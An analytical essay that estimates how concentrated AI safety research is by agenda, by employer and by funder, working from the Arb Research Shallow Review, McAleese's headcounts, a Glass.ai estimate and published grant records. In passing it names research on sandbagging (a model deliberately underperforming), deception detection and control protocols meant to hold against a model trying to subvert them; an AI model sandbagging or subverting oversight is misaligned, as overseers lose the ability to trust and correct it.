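Some of the large entries also contain repeats. The red-teaming list includes the same paper on agentic misalignment twice, the auditing tool Petri twice, and a post in which Open Philanthropy describes the research it wants to fund. The capability evaluations list includes two repeats and the $40 million call for proposals. Removing the four repeats and the two funding items raises the effective number only from 41.8 to 42.8.

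Listing one paper under several agendas has a larger effect. At least four of the eleven outputs under lie and deception detectors also appear under other agendas: two under extracting latent knowledge, one under sandbagging evaluations (tests of whether a model deliberately underperforms) and one under deception evaluations. The figure of 772 is therefore the number of listings, and there are fewer separate papers. Counting each of the four as half a paper under each agenda reduces the total for lie and deception detectors from 11 to 9.

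A few categories are not really agendas. "Other evals", with 20 listings, and "other interpretability", with 19, hold papers that fit nowhere else. "Various redteams", the largest category, is also partly a catch-all. The formula treats each of these as one coherent line of research, which gives an effective number of 42. Counting every paper in them as its own agenda raises that to 58. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and finding it would require reading the 96 papers.

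The tilt towards publishable work is harder to correct. The reviewers read papers and blog posts and mostly ignored private documents and chat servers. They name Conjecture's cognitive software project and two other organisations as active but without public output in 2025, so the calculation leaves these out. The tilt is probably strongest inside companies. Safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that block harmful requests to a deployed model, have only six listings, or 0.8 percent of the total, although the reviewers think more than 100 FTEs work on them.

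Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for updating the 2023 edition. Open Philanthropy also supported the 2025 edition and funds many of the agendas on the list. Researchers with a grant are likely to be better known to the reviewers, and their work is probably easier to find. There is no sign that the funder influenced the selection, and the reviewers have published their code and all 3,300 candidate links, so readers can check what they left out. But the list alone is not enough to show that the funder's grantees dominate the field.

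### Comparing one year with another

The published editions are not consistent enough to show a trend in these figures from 2023 to 2025.

The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would have produced about 360. Most of the other 440 links must come from a more thorough search. As the reviewers put it, "We looked harder and the field has grown." A more thorough search mainly adds small and obscure agendas, so the field will look more varied even if nothing in it has changed.

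The categories also change. The reviewers say the 2025 taxonomy is specific to that year. Its main division is between black-box and white-box work, where previously it had been between controlling models and understanding them. The reviewers also say their agendas are now less "charisma-based" (tied to particular leaders) and more about the type of solution. "Better data", model specifications (written rules for how a model should behave) and character training are new headings in 2025.

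Those are some of the same categories that lowered the effective number from 42 to 33 when merged. If an earlier edition had put the ten agendas into two, splitting them would have raised the effective number by a quarter without anyone changing what they work on. Some new categories do reflect new research, but the number of categories rises by one whether a category is new research or split from an old one. Emergent misalignment, for example, was a new agenda that quickly attracted a stream of papers, and the reviewers gave it 17 listings.

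Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar. The 2023 edition listed his agenda as "Social-instinct AGI". The 2024 edition left it out at first, but the reviewers restored it under the heading "Control the thing" after Byrnes mentioned the omission in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*. In 2025 it became "Brainlike-AGI Safety", in the section on safety by construction. Someone matching agendas by name would wrongly conclude that one agenda had ended and a new one had replaced it.

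Some agendas really do disappear. The reviewers keep a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which in 2025 included half of the work at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. Over a period that long, it may be impossible to compare individual agendas, and only broad categories will last.

The remedy is to recode all three editions into one scheme. The analyst picks perhaps 15 to 25 categories, writes a rule for each, and fixes them before calculating any totals. Every link then goes into exactly one category. The Shallow Reviews also differ on whether work can belong to more than one category. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, was meant to map each piece of work to one cluster but reports substantial overlap between the categories, while the 2025 edition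 allows several agendas per paper.

The three editions contain about 1,300 links. At five minutes each, sorting them would take a little over 100 hours, plus the time for a second person to code a sample.

Recoding doesn't correct for the difference in search effort, so the analyst also has to either run the 2025 search terms on papers from 2023 and 2024 or cut the 2025 list down to what the earlier method would have found. Rerunning the search is better, and the published code makes it possible. If neither is practical, reporting the shares of the largest categories is safer than reporting the number of agendas.

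### Sorting the labs' papers by topic

A count by agenda for the whole field can hide that one kind of employer works on only a few topics. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted frontier labs' safety papers by topic. A count like this is easier to defend than one for the whole field, because it is simple to check whether a paper has authors at a lab. Counting papers also understates the importance of the labs' work, since their researchers can apply the results to the most widely used models.

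Arb's 2025 table could be used for an update, but an analyst would first have to assign each of its 53 outputs to an agenda, because the company entries are not divided by topic. The table lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI (13 in the review's text), 6 for Meta, and none for xAI or the Chinese companies. These counts give an effective number of labs of 3.4.

The resulting shares would be rough, since adding or removing one paper changes a topic's share by about two percentage points. They would also cover only what the labs choose to publish. If a topic has no papers, the lab may not study it, or may keep the work private, as the six listings for safeguards suggest.

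### From papers to people

Counting people instead of papers is one way to include unpublished work. Arb's table estimates the FTEs working on each agenda, but the ranges are very wide. The estimate is 5 to 50 for control and 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Of the 63 agendas that have an estimate, 16 have an upper figure at least ten times the lower one. Another three are listed only as "100+".

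Eleven agendas have no estimate. They include agent foundations, which develops mathematical theories of agency (10 listings), character training (13), model specifications (11) and the two entries for iterative alignment. Elsewhere in the review, Arb Research puts iterative alignment at more than 500 FTEs, so the column omits what is probably the largest group.

The totals also seem too high. The low ends of the ranges add up to 1,142 FTEs, and the high ends add up to 2,872 if "100+" is counted as exactly 100. A separate count found about 620 people known for technical AI safety. FTEs should divide each person's time among agendas, so even the lowest total is nearly twice what it should be. The reviewers probably counted some people under several agendas, and the ranges probably include many academics and company staff whom the other count leaves out.

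The next table gives the order 2 effective number for several versions of the headcount. The versions that include iterative alignment count it as one agenda of 500 people in the black-box section.

| Estimate used | Effective number of agendas | Effective number of sections |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of every range | 22 | 3.5 |
| Top of every range | 36 | 3.7 |
| Bottom, plus iterative alignment | 9 | 2.9 |
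| Top, plus iterative alignment | 24 | 3.4 |

The agenda-level estimate ranges from 9 to 36, which is too wide to be of much use. The range would be wider if some agendas were near the top of their ranges and others near the bottom. An analyst who needs an agenda-level figure should draw a random value from each agenda's range several thousand times and report the spread of results.

The effective number of sections, by contrast, stays between 2.9 and 3.7 whichever estimates the analyst uses, and errors about individual agendas partly cancel when added together. Even with iterative alignment excluded, black-box work, interpretability and evaluations together have between 88 and 92 percent of the estimated FTEs, compared with 79 percent of the listings. Theory has 65 listings but only 14 to 73 FTEs, a range that excludes agent foundations. So the field looks more concentrated by people than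 by papers, and the reviewers' guesses would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to reverse this.

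## Counting researchers and the share who work at frontier labs

Arb Research's headcounts by agenda are too high, partly because one researcher can work on several agendas. Counting people by organisation is easier because few researchers have several employers, and it directly tests the claim that alignment research depends on a few labs. But the share who work at frontier labs depends heavily on the source. One public count implies that these labs employ about 14 percent of the field's technical staff. Replacing its figures for the labs with another source's raises that to about 42 percent.

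### McAleese's list of organisations

Stephen McAleese has published two counts on the forums where much alignment research appears. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical AI safety at about 300 FTEs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 620 FTEs at 68 active organisations, a total that Arb's ranges exceed. He also fitted an exponential curve to 2010–2025, which gave annual growth of 21 percent in staff and 24 percent in organisations.

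He found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, and then visited their websites himself. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at the number of researchers. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic he relied partly on their published agendas and papers, and tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

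| Organisation | FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 6.6% |
| METR | 31 | 5.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5.0% |
| Apart Research | 30 | 5.0% |
| Goodfire (an interpretability company) | 29 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.5% |
| 59 others | 379 | 62.7% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 of the 604 FTEs, or 14 percent. The squares of the 66 entries sum to 11,816, and 604² is 364,816, so the Herfindahl index is 0.032. The effective number of organisations is 31, or 43 at order 1. The field looks widely spread by employer, and the largest employer is a government body.

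The total is 604 rather than 620 because a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the corrected post has one entry of 30. He originally stated totals of 620 FTEs and 68 organisations, but the active rows in that version add up to 624 FTEs at 67 organisations. The corrected rows add up to 604 FTEs, but they cover 66 active organisations, not the 67 given in the text. The effective number is 31 in both versions, so these errors don't affect the result.

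McAleese also gave each organisation a single research category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 15 at OpenAI as working on the safety of language models. Anthropic has safety staff who do other things, so the list is of little use for estimating how many people at each lab work on each agenda.

### What the list leaves out

A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, commented that the post really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Like similar counts, it misses academics who don't use the AI safety label, and the commenter expected this undercount to be larger than the overcount from staff at safety organisations who do other work. The commenter also said that the list lacked many Chinese groups, even some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, and that its figure of 10 for CHAI was a major undercount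 and 18 would be a better estimate.

McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field. His count would miss someone who splits their time between ordinary language-model research and new alignment methods, and he said he might add an "other" category for such people. He said he had tried to list as many organisations as he could, and asked for any he had missed. When another reader supplied some, he replied that he had not come across them in his search and would work on including them.

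Correcting CHAI's entry lowers the labs' share only from 14.1 to 13.9 percent, but the missing academics could matter a great deal. One reader compared the 2025 post with the 2022 one and noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for past years upwards. The reader suggested that each time McAleese counts, he finds people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the 2025 total is probably 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese thought the revisions came partly from including more organisations and partly from a change in how he modelled earlier years, which would weaken the inference.

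Readers also thought his figures for the labs were too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30, and another was surprised by how few he had counted at DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating both. He pointed out that many employees may work on safety some of the time, which would add up to a substantial number of FTEs.

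Leaving out academics makes the labs' share look too high, and leaving out lab staff makes it look too low. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a better count of lab staff.

### A count of the labs' own staff

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, asked the labs how many people they had working on safety. They declined to answer, so she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The result appeared in March 2026, in her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mint reprinted it as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

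Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time to make AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four have more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff make up at most 3.4 percent of the total. The column gives a separate count only for Anthropic, at 119.

The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure, or making sure that chatbots don't harm users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The description "full-time" can't be right for all of these people.

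OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again refused to supply their own. Anthropic said that it embeds safety across all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees have reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job. The labs have an interest in a high number. A low number would support Olson's argument that they neglect safety, but the generous definition pushes the count up.

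Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 leaves 519 people outside the labs and brings the total to 892. The labs' share is then 42 percent, or 41 percent starting from McAleese's original total of 620. The effective number of organisations also falls, to 14 if Anthropic has 119 people and the other 254 are divided equally between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The column doesn't give the split of those 254 among three companies, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 18, still far below 31.

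### Why the two sources disagree

Anthropic is the only company for which both sources give a figure, and Glass.ai found three times as many safety staff there as McAleese did. The gap between their totals therefore can't be mainly due to xAI, which McAleese leaves out.

Growth explains some of the gap. McAleese counted in September 2025, six months before the column. Anthropic had 1,097 employees at some point in 2025, according to Contrary Research. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to its share prospectus, as cited by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the company grew at a steady rate and its safety staff kept pace, McAleese's 40 people would have become between 60 and 115 by March 2026, depending on when in 2025 the company had 1,097 employees. Growth could therefore account for anything from under a third of the gap to nearly all of it. The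 lower end seems more likely, because readers thought 40 was too few even in 2025.

The definitions also differ, since McAleese's covers research teams and Glass.ai's covers anyone who makes the product safer. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, would count under Glass.ai's definition but probably not under McAleese's.

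Security staff may be a larger group. According to an analysis cited in an April 2026 review of AI safety hiring, nearly half of the AI labs' vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, required information-security skills. Protecting a model from theft is safety work in a broad sense, but Arb's reviewers would not call it technical AI safety. If the vacancies resemble the existing staff, counting security staff could change a lab's figure by a large fraction.

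McAleese worked partly from publications, so he would miss people whose work stays inside their company. Glass.ai worked from job profiles and would miss people who don't advertise what they do.

The 42 percent figure is also flawed, because it uses a wide definition for the labs and a narrow one for everybody else. Including security staff, temporary fellows and bug hunters at universities and non-profits would raise the count there too. The table below shows how much the share depends on these definitions. The columns take the labs' staff as McAleese's 85, half of Olson's 373, or all 373. The rows take the staff elsewhere as McAleese's 519, or increase it by the 50 and 100 percent that his reader suggested.

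| Staff outside the labs | 85 at the labs | 187 at the labs | 373 at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 519 | 14% | 26% | 42% |
| 779 | 10% | 19% | 32% |
| 1,038 | 8% | 15% | 26% |

The two published figures are at either end of the top row. The middle column is probably closer to the truth for research staff. It assumes that half of Glass.ai's people do research, which is plausible but only a guess. Neither source is meant to count the 500 or more people who do iterative alignment, many of them at these companies. If 500 such people all worked at the labs, including them would raise the labs' share to between 36 and 63 percent, depending on the version.

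A lab's share of the staff may also understate or overstate its influence. Olson reports that one person was the primary author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document of moral guidelines for its model Claude. Far more people will use a model trained on that document than will read a typical safety paper, but a headcount includes its primary author as only one person.

### What has changed since 2022

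McAleese's 2025 post contains graphs of staff numbers back to 2010, but they can't be used to work out the labs' share in earlier years. He explained in the comments that he assumed each organisation had its current number of staff from the day it was founded. The graphs therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the figure for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed.

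The assumption produces a trend in the labs' share by itself:

| Year | Total under this assumption | Staff at the three labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 264 | 85 | 32% |
| 2022 | 386 | 85 | 22% |
| 2023 | 522 | 85 | 16% |
| 2025 | 604 | 85 | 14% |

The labs' share falls by more than half in four years, but this decline comes from the assumption rather than from observed headcounts. The three labs already existed in 2021, so under the assumption they can't grow, and every new non-profit or university group reduces their share. The growth rate of 21 percent a year depends on the same assumption, since McAleese fitted it to these reconstructed totals. His estimate for 2022, made at the time, was 277, far below the 386 that the assumption produces.

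His 2022 post is better evidence because he was estimating that year's staff numbers. It has low and high bounds as well as a central figure.

| Lab | 2022, McAleese | 2025, McAleese | March 2026, Glass.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5 to 40) | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5 to 60) | 30 | no separate figure |
| OpenAI | 20 (5 to 50) | 15 | no separate figure |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | no separate figure |
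| All labs listed | 55 | 85 | 373 |

The labs' share seems to have fallen from 20 percent in 2022 (55 of 277 researchers) to 14 percent in 2025. But the 2022 estimate is very uncertain, and the labs' share that year could have been anywhere from 6 to 40 percent even if the figures for everyone else are correct. The 2022 total also includes 80 people listed as "other" (independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes), a category the 2025 list doesn't have. Without them, the labs' share in 2022 rises to 28 percent, and the apparent fall is more than twice as large.

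Other differences between the two lists reflect revised estimates. CHAI goes from 25 researchers to 10, although a CHAI researcher puts the 2025 figure at 18. Other people's estimates in 2022 varied just as much. McAleese quoted figures of 100, 150, and 100 to 200 for technical staff, and an 80,000 Hours estimate that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Comparing headcounts for 2022 and 2025 can support the claim that the field grew substantially, but it can't show whether the labs' share rose or fell.

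#### New employers

The founding dates in the 2025 list are more reliable than its staff numbers for earlier years. Organisations founded in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 FTEs, or 40 percent. They include the UK AI Security Institute with 50, METR with 31, Goodfire with 29 and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, with 19. A few dates are doubtful. For example, the list gives 2023 for ACS, a research group in Prague, but the 2022 count already includes it, with two people. Even so, hundreds of technical safety jobs are now at non-lab employers that opened after 2022. The labs were hiring too, so their share may not have fallen.

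Anthropic was hiring fastest. In April 2022 the whole company had about 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). By November 2024 it had 950, and by September 2026 about 5,300. Safety staff's share of the company is easy to confuse with Anthropic's share of the field. If 15 of Anthropic's 40 employees worked on safety in 2022, they were 38 percent of the company and 5 percent of the field. The 40 safety staff in McAleese's 2025 list were under 4 percent of the company but nearly 7 percent of the field. Safety can therefore be a shrinking part of Anthropic even as the field relies more on Anthropic.

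#### Teams that closed

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised its safety teams, and commentators have treated each change as a loss of safety research. It announced the Superalignment team in 2023, promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, and dissolved it within a year. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* recounts that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, went to Anthropic and became co-lead of its Alignment Science team. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

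*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tests whether models pose catastrophic risks, and had moved senior staff into other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

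Both accounts could describe the same people doing the same jobs, so a closure is weak evidence about headcount unless someone traces where the staff went. The labs' combined share changes only when researchers move into or out of the labs, not when they move between them, as Andrea Vallone did when she left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*).

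Closures make later counts harder. When a company merges safety with research, job titles no longer show who works on safety, and a firm like Glass.ai has to decide how to classify hundreds of people called "member of technical staff". Some departures are also large relative to a narrow count but tiny relative to a wide one. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the same week that Robinson resigned, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Three people would be a fifth of McAleese's 2025 figure for OpenAI, but less than one percent of Glass.ai's figure for the four labs.

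#### Publications and hiring

Publications have dates, so using them avoids having to reconstruct the past. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model classify each title as safety, capabilities or other, then estimated how the safety share changed over time at each company. The estimated share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

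The fall at Anthropic is the most surprising result and also the least secure. A commenter noted that the company puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched, and Finke agreed that he would need to do a second version. Another commenter objected that labs publish little of their research on making language models more capable, so the ratio of published safety work to published capabilities work is weak evidence of how a lab divides its staff. Finke's figures also describe only the mix of research inside each company, so even a perfect version would not show how much of the world's alignment research the labs do.

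The 2026 review of hiring suggests that the field has outgrown McAleese's list. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical AI safety fellowships that year. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. At that rate, 2,000 graduates would supply 1,600 new researchers, over two and a half times the 604 on the 2025 list, whereas 21 percent growth from 604 would add only about 127.

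Some of the difference must come from people who do more than one fellowship, and from shorter programmes whose graduates leave the field more often. The review also warns that organisations struggle to find senior researchers to supervise juniors, which limits how many they can hire. Still, a pipeline of this size is hard to reconcile with a field of 600. The missing researchers could be at labs, in universities, at small new organisations or in other careers, and each possibility would change the labs' share differently.

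### A procedure for counting staff at the labs

An estimate of the labs' share should use the same counting rules for the labs and everyone else. The following steps would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Choose one date and use it for every organisation. To count an earlier year, use the start and end dates on public job profiles and archived copies of team pages, and never project present staff backwards. People who have deleted their profiles will be missing, so check a sample against the authors of that year's papers.
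2. Write one definition of a safety role, and apply it to jobs rather than to employers or team names. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did something similar for AI development as a whole. It defined the roles as ones that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, trained a classifier to find them in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and estimated the size of the workforce from employee profiles. For alignment, the definition could start from the narrow rule, which counts people whose work is mainly devoted to safety, and then state whether security staff, authors of safety reports, temporary fellows and bug-bounty participants count.
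3. Give each lab a low and a high figure. The low one should include only people whose papers, profile or team make their role clear. The high one should add the doubtful cases, such as technical staff with a generic title who have appeared on a safety paper. Convert part-time work into FTEs in both.
4. Do the same for universities, non-profits, government bodies and Chinese groups. Without this step the labs get a wide count and everyone else a narrow one, which is how the 42 percent figure arose.
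5. Calculate the lowest share from the labs' low figures and everyone else's high ones, and the highest share the other way round. With the rough numbers in the table above, the range is 8 to 42 percent. Claim that the share has changed between two years only if the ranges for those years do not overlap. The range for 2022 is at least as wide as 6 to 40 percent, so at present no such claim is possible.
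6. Send each lab its range before publishing and ask whether the true number falls inside it. A company that won't disclose its headcount may be willing to answer yes or no.

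## Tracing the money and the share held by the largest funders

Philanthropic funders publish many of their grants, so outsiders can check their giving more closely than a lab's headcount. The records mostly support the claim that alignment research depends on a few funders. By one calculation below, Coefficient Giving provided about 70 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, making that funding about as concentrated as if two funders had each given half. Including the labs' spending on their own safety teams lowers Coefficient's share to between 28 and 61 percent, depending on the staff count and cost per person used.

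### What the public records contain

Coefficient's grants database is the largest public record, but it is incomplete. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) warned that it gives an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation he runs. The database generally leaves out grants that Coefficient recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which supplies most of Coefficient's money. These other donors accounted for about 15 percent of the funds Coefficient raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they gave more than $200 million out of a total of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Both figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, including global health, so the share of AI funding missing from the database could be larger or smaller. Berger also said that Coefficient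 might retire the database, so anyone who uses it should keep a dated copy.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Outside estimates differ. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published around the end of 2025, put the amount since January 2024 at more than $205 million, well under half of Coefficient's two-year total of $519 million. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a forum digest, gives about $400 million for 2025 alone, based on the public grants of two Coefficient funds. The scopes differ, and funders may post grants months after approving them, so an analyst should record the source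 and date of every total.

The other records vary in quality.

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists past grants on its website. They cover more than AI. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), which he updated in January 2025, attributes $13.2 million of its $19.86 million in 2024 to AI safety.
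- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants to individuals and new projects. It made over 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which runs it. EA Funds is now closing it and opening a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million of seed money. The new fund will list public grants in a database and include private ones only in its totals.
- Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, makes everything public. It handled 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million.
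- Companies and governments usually announce the size of a programme and disclose less about payments. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, but McAleese counted only $3 million from it in 2024. He counted $9.9 million that year from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI had also announced at $10 million.

### Cleaning the grant list

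McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its mean was $1.67 million, so a minority of grants accounts for most of the money. LTFF's 820 grants total about a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient recently approved for Resolution. An analyst with a week can read the descriptions of the largest grants and sort the rest by a simple rule.

#### Separating research from everything else

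Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* divides its grants into those that make AI's capabilities and risks more visible, develop safeguards, or build talent and institutions. These categories do not separate technical research from policy. The examples of safeguard work in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) include both Redwood Research, which designs protocols that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them, and think tanks that study controls on AI chips. The visibility category includes both a test of models' hacking skills and Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI.

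It is better to label each grant as technical alignment research, tests of capabilities, policy, training and careers, or general support. General support needs to be divided among the other four labels, since the recipient can spend it on anything. The recipient's public staff list is one reasonable guide to the proportions.

Coefficient's share depends heavily on how its grants are labelled. In 2024 its technical safety team gave $46 million, about $25 million of which went to benchmarks for the capabilities of AI agents. McAleese, working from the database, put Coefficient's AI safety grants that year at $63.6 million. He also counted $24.7 million from other philanthropic funders: SFF, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), LTFF, Manifund and a small remainder. The table holds that $24.7 million fixed and changes only which Coefficient grants are counted.

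| What counts as Coefficient's giving in 2024 | Amount | Its share of philanthropy | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety without capability benchmarks | $21M | 46% | 3.2 |
| All technical safety | $46M | 65% | 2.1 |
| McAleese's selection from the database | $63.6M | 72% | 1.8 |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | 87% | 1.3 |

The top and bottom rows miscount the money from Coefficient's peers, in opposite directions. A narrow count should also shrink SFF's figure, because some of its grants went to policy. A wide count should include Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors that McAleese's list omits and that moved somewhat less than $30 million in 2024. Adding $30 million for Longview lowers the 87 percent to 75 percent.

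#### Spreading grants over their years

Funders usually report a multi-year grant in full in the year they approve it. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. These commitments total more than $138 million, but spending averages only about $58 million a year. An estimate of 2026 spending should include that $58 million and the parts of earlier grants that fall in 2026.

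Spreading multi-year grants over their terms would matter little if a funder gave the same amount every year, since payments from old grants would fill the gap. Coefficient's commitments are roughly tripling, so the correction is large. If half of its money in both 2025 and 2026 went into three-year grants and the rest into one-year grants, it would spend $725 million in 2026 rather than $1 billion. That total is made up of $500 million in one-year grants, $167 million from new three-year grants and $58 million from the previous year's. The one-half share is invented because Coefficient does not publish the real figure.

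#### Counting regranted money once

Some funds give to other funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of LTFF's money in 2022, and in 2023 it gave the fund $3.1 million. If the table includes both funds' grants in full, it counts that money twice. McAleese subtracts it from Open Philanthropy's total, so it counts under LTFF, which chose the final recipients. Subtracting it from LTFF's total would count it under Open Philanthropy, the original donor. Either method is defensible, but the analyst should use the same one throughout.

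The newest example is Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $20 million in 2026. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others, so much of it may already be counted in other rows of the 2026 table below. Some of Coefficient's money goes to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started making its own grants in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund. Removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund from the table would change Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

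#### Marking what funders have actually paid

Each row also needs a status: announced, committed, paid or returned. A reader of McAleese's post projected $30 million from FLI for 2024, assuming that FLI could get $300 million for a cryptocurrency gift of about $600 million and would spread that over ten years. McAleese later estimated FLI's AI safety grants for 2024 at $5 million. Announcements can also understate later giving. Coefficient said in its March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it committed $352 million in August alone.

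### From the FTX collapse to 2024

The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, opened in February 2022. McAleese estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. McAleese therefore excludes grants made after the start of August, although some earlier grants may not have been paid in full.

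He gives no 2022 figure for Open Philanthropy, but he puts its AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million. A rough estimate for 2022 is therefore $48 million, the yearly average if the total runs to the end of 2023. SFF gave about $18 million to all causes in 2022. If two-thirds went to AI safety, as in 2024, that is $12 million. The table's $4 million for LTFF assumes that it gave about as much in 2022 as in 2023.

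| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $48M (average year) | $46M | $63.6M |
| FTX Future Fund | $32M | – | – |
| SFF | $12M (estimate) | $30M | $13.2M |
| LTFF | $4M (estimate) | $4.3M | $4M |
| FLI, Manifund and others | no figure | no figure | $7.5M |
| Philanthropic total | $96M | $80M | $88M |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 50% | 57% | 72% |
| Effective number of funders | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

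The 2022 column is the least reliable, because Open Philanthropy's giving varied a lot from year to year. If it gave $96 million that year, its share was 67 percent and the effective number of funders was 2.0. If it gave $24 million, the Future Fund was the largest funder, with 44 percent, and the effective number was 2.9. Philanthropy was less concentrated in 2022 than in 2024 in all three versions, although the difference is small if Open Philanthropy gave $96 million.

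Removing the Future Fund from the 2022 column to reflect its collapse raises Open Philanthropy's share from 50 to 75 percent and cuts the effective number of funders to 1.7. The Future Fund had been giving over $5 million a month. By July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth was reporting that grantmakers' main shortage had shifted from good projects to money.

Several small funds opened around that time. Lightspeed Grants planned to give away $5 million in its first round, Manifund's regranting programme had about $2 million, and the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund had a little over $1 million. Together they came to about a quarter of what the Future Fund gave in half a year. Lightspeed's main funder was Tallinn, who already funded SFF, so counting funds would have shown more diversity than counting donors. SFF filled more of the gap, giving about $30 million in 2023, but it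 gave less than half as much to AI safety the next year.

Government and company programmes began in the same period. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Adding $10 million for the NSF, $9.9 million from OpenAI and $3 million from the AI Safety Fund brings McAleese's 2024 total to $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy's share falls from 72 to 57 percent, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.8. These programmes had fixed budgets, so they may not appear in the following year's table.

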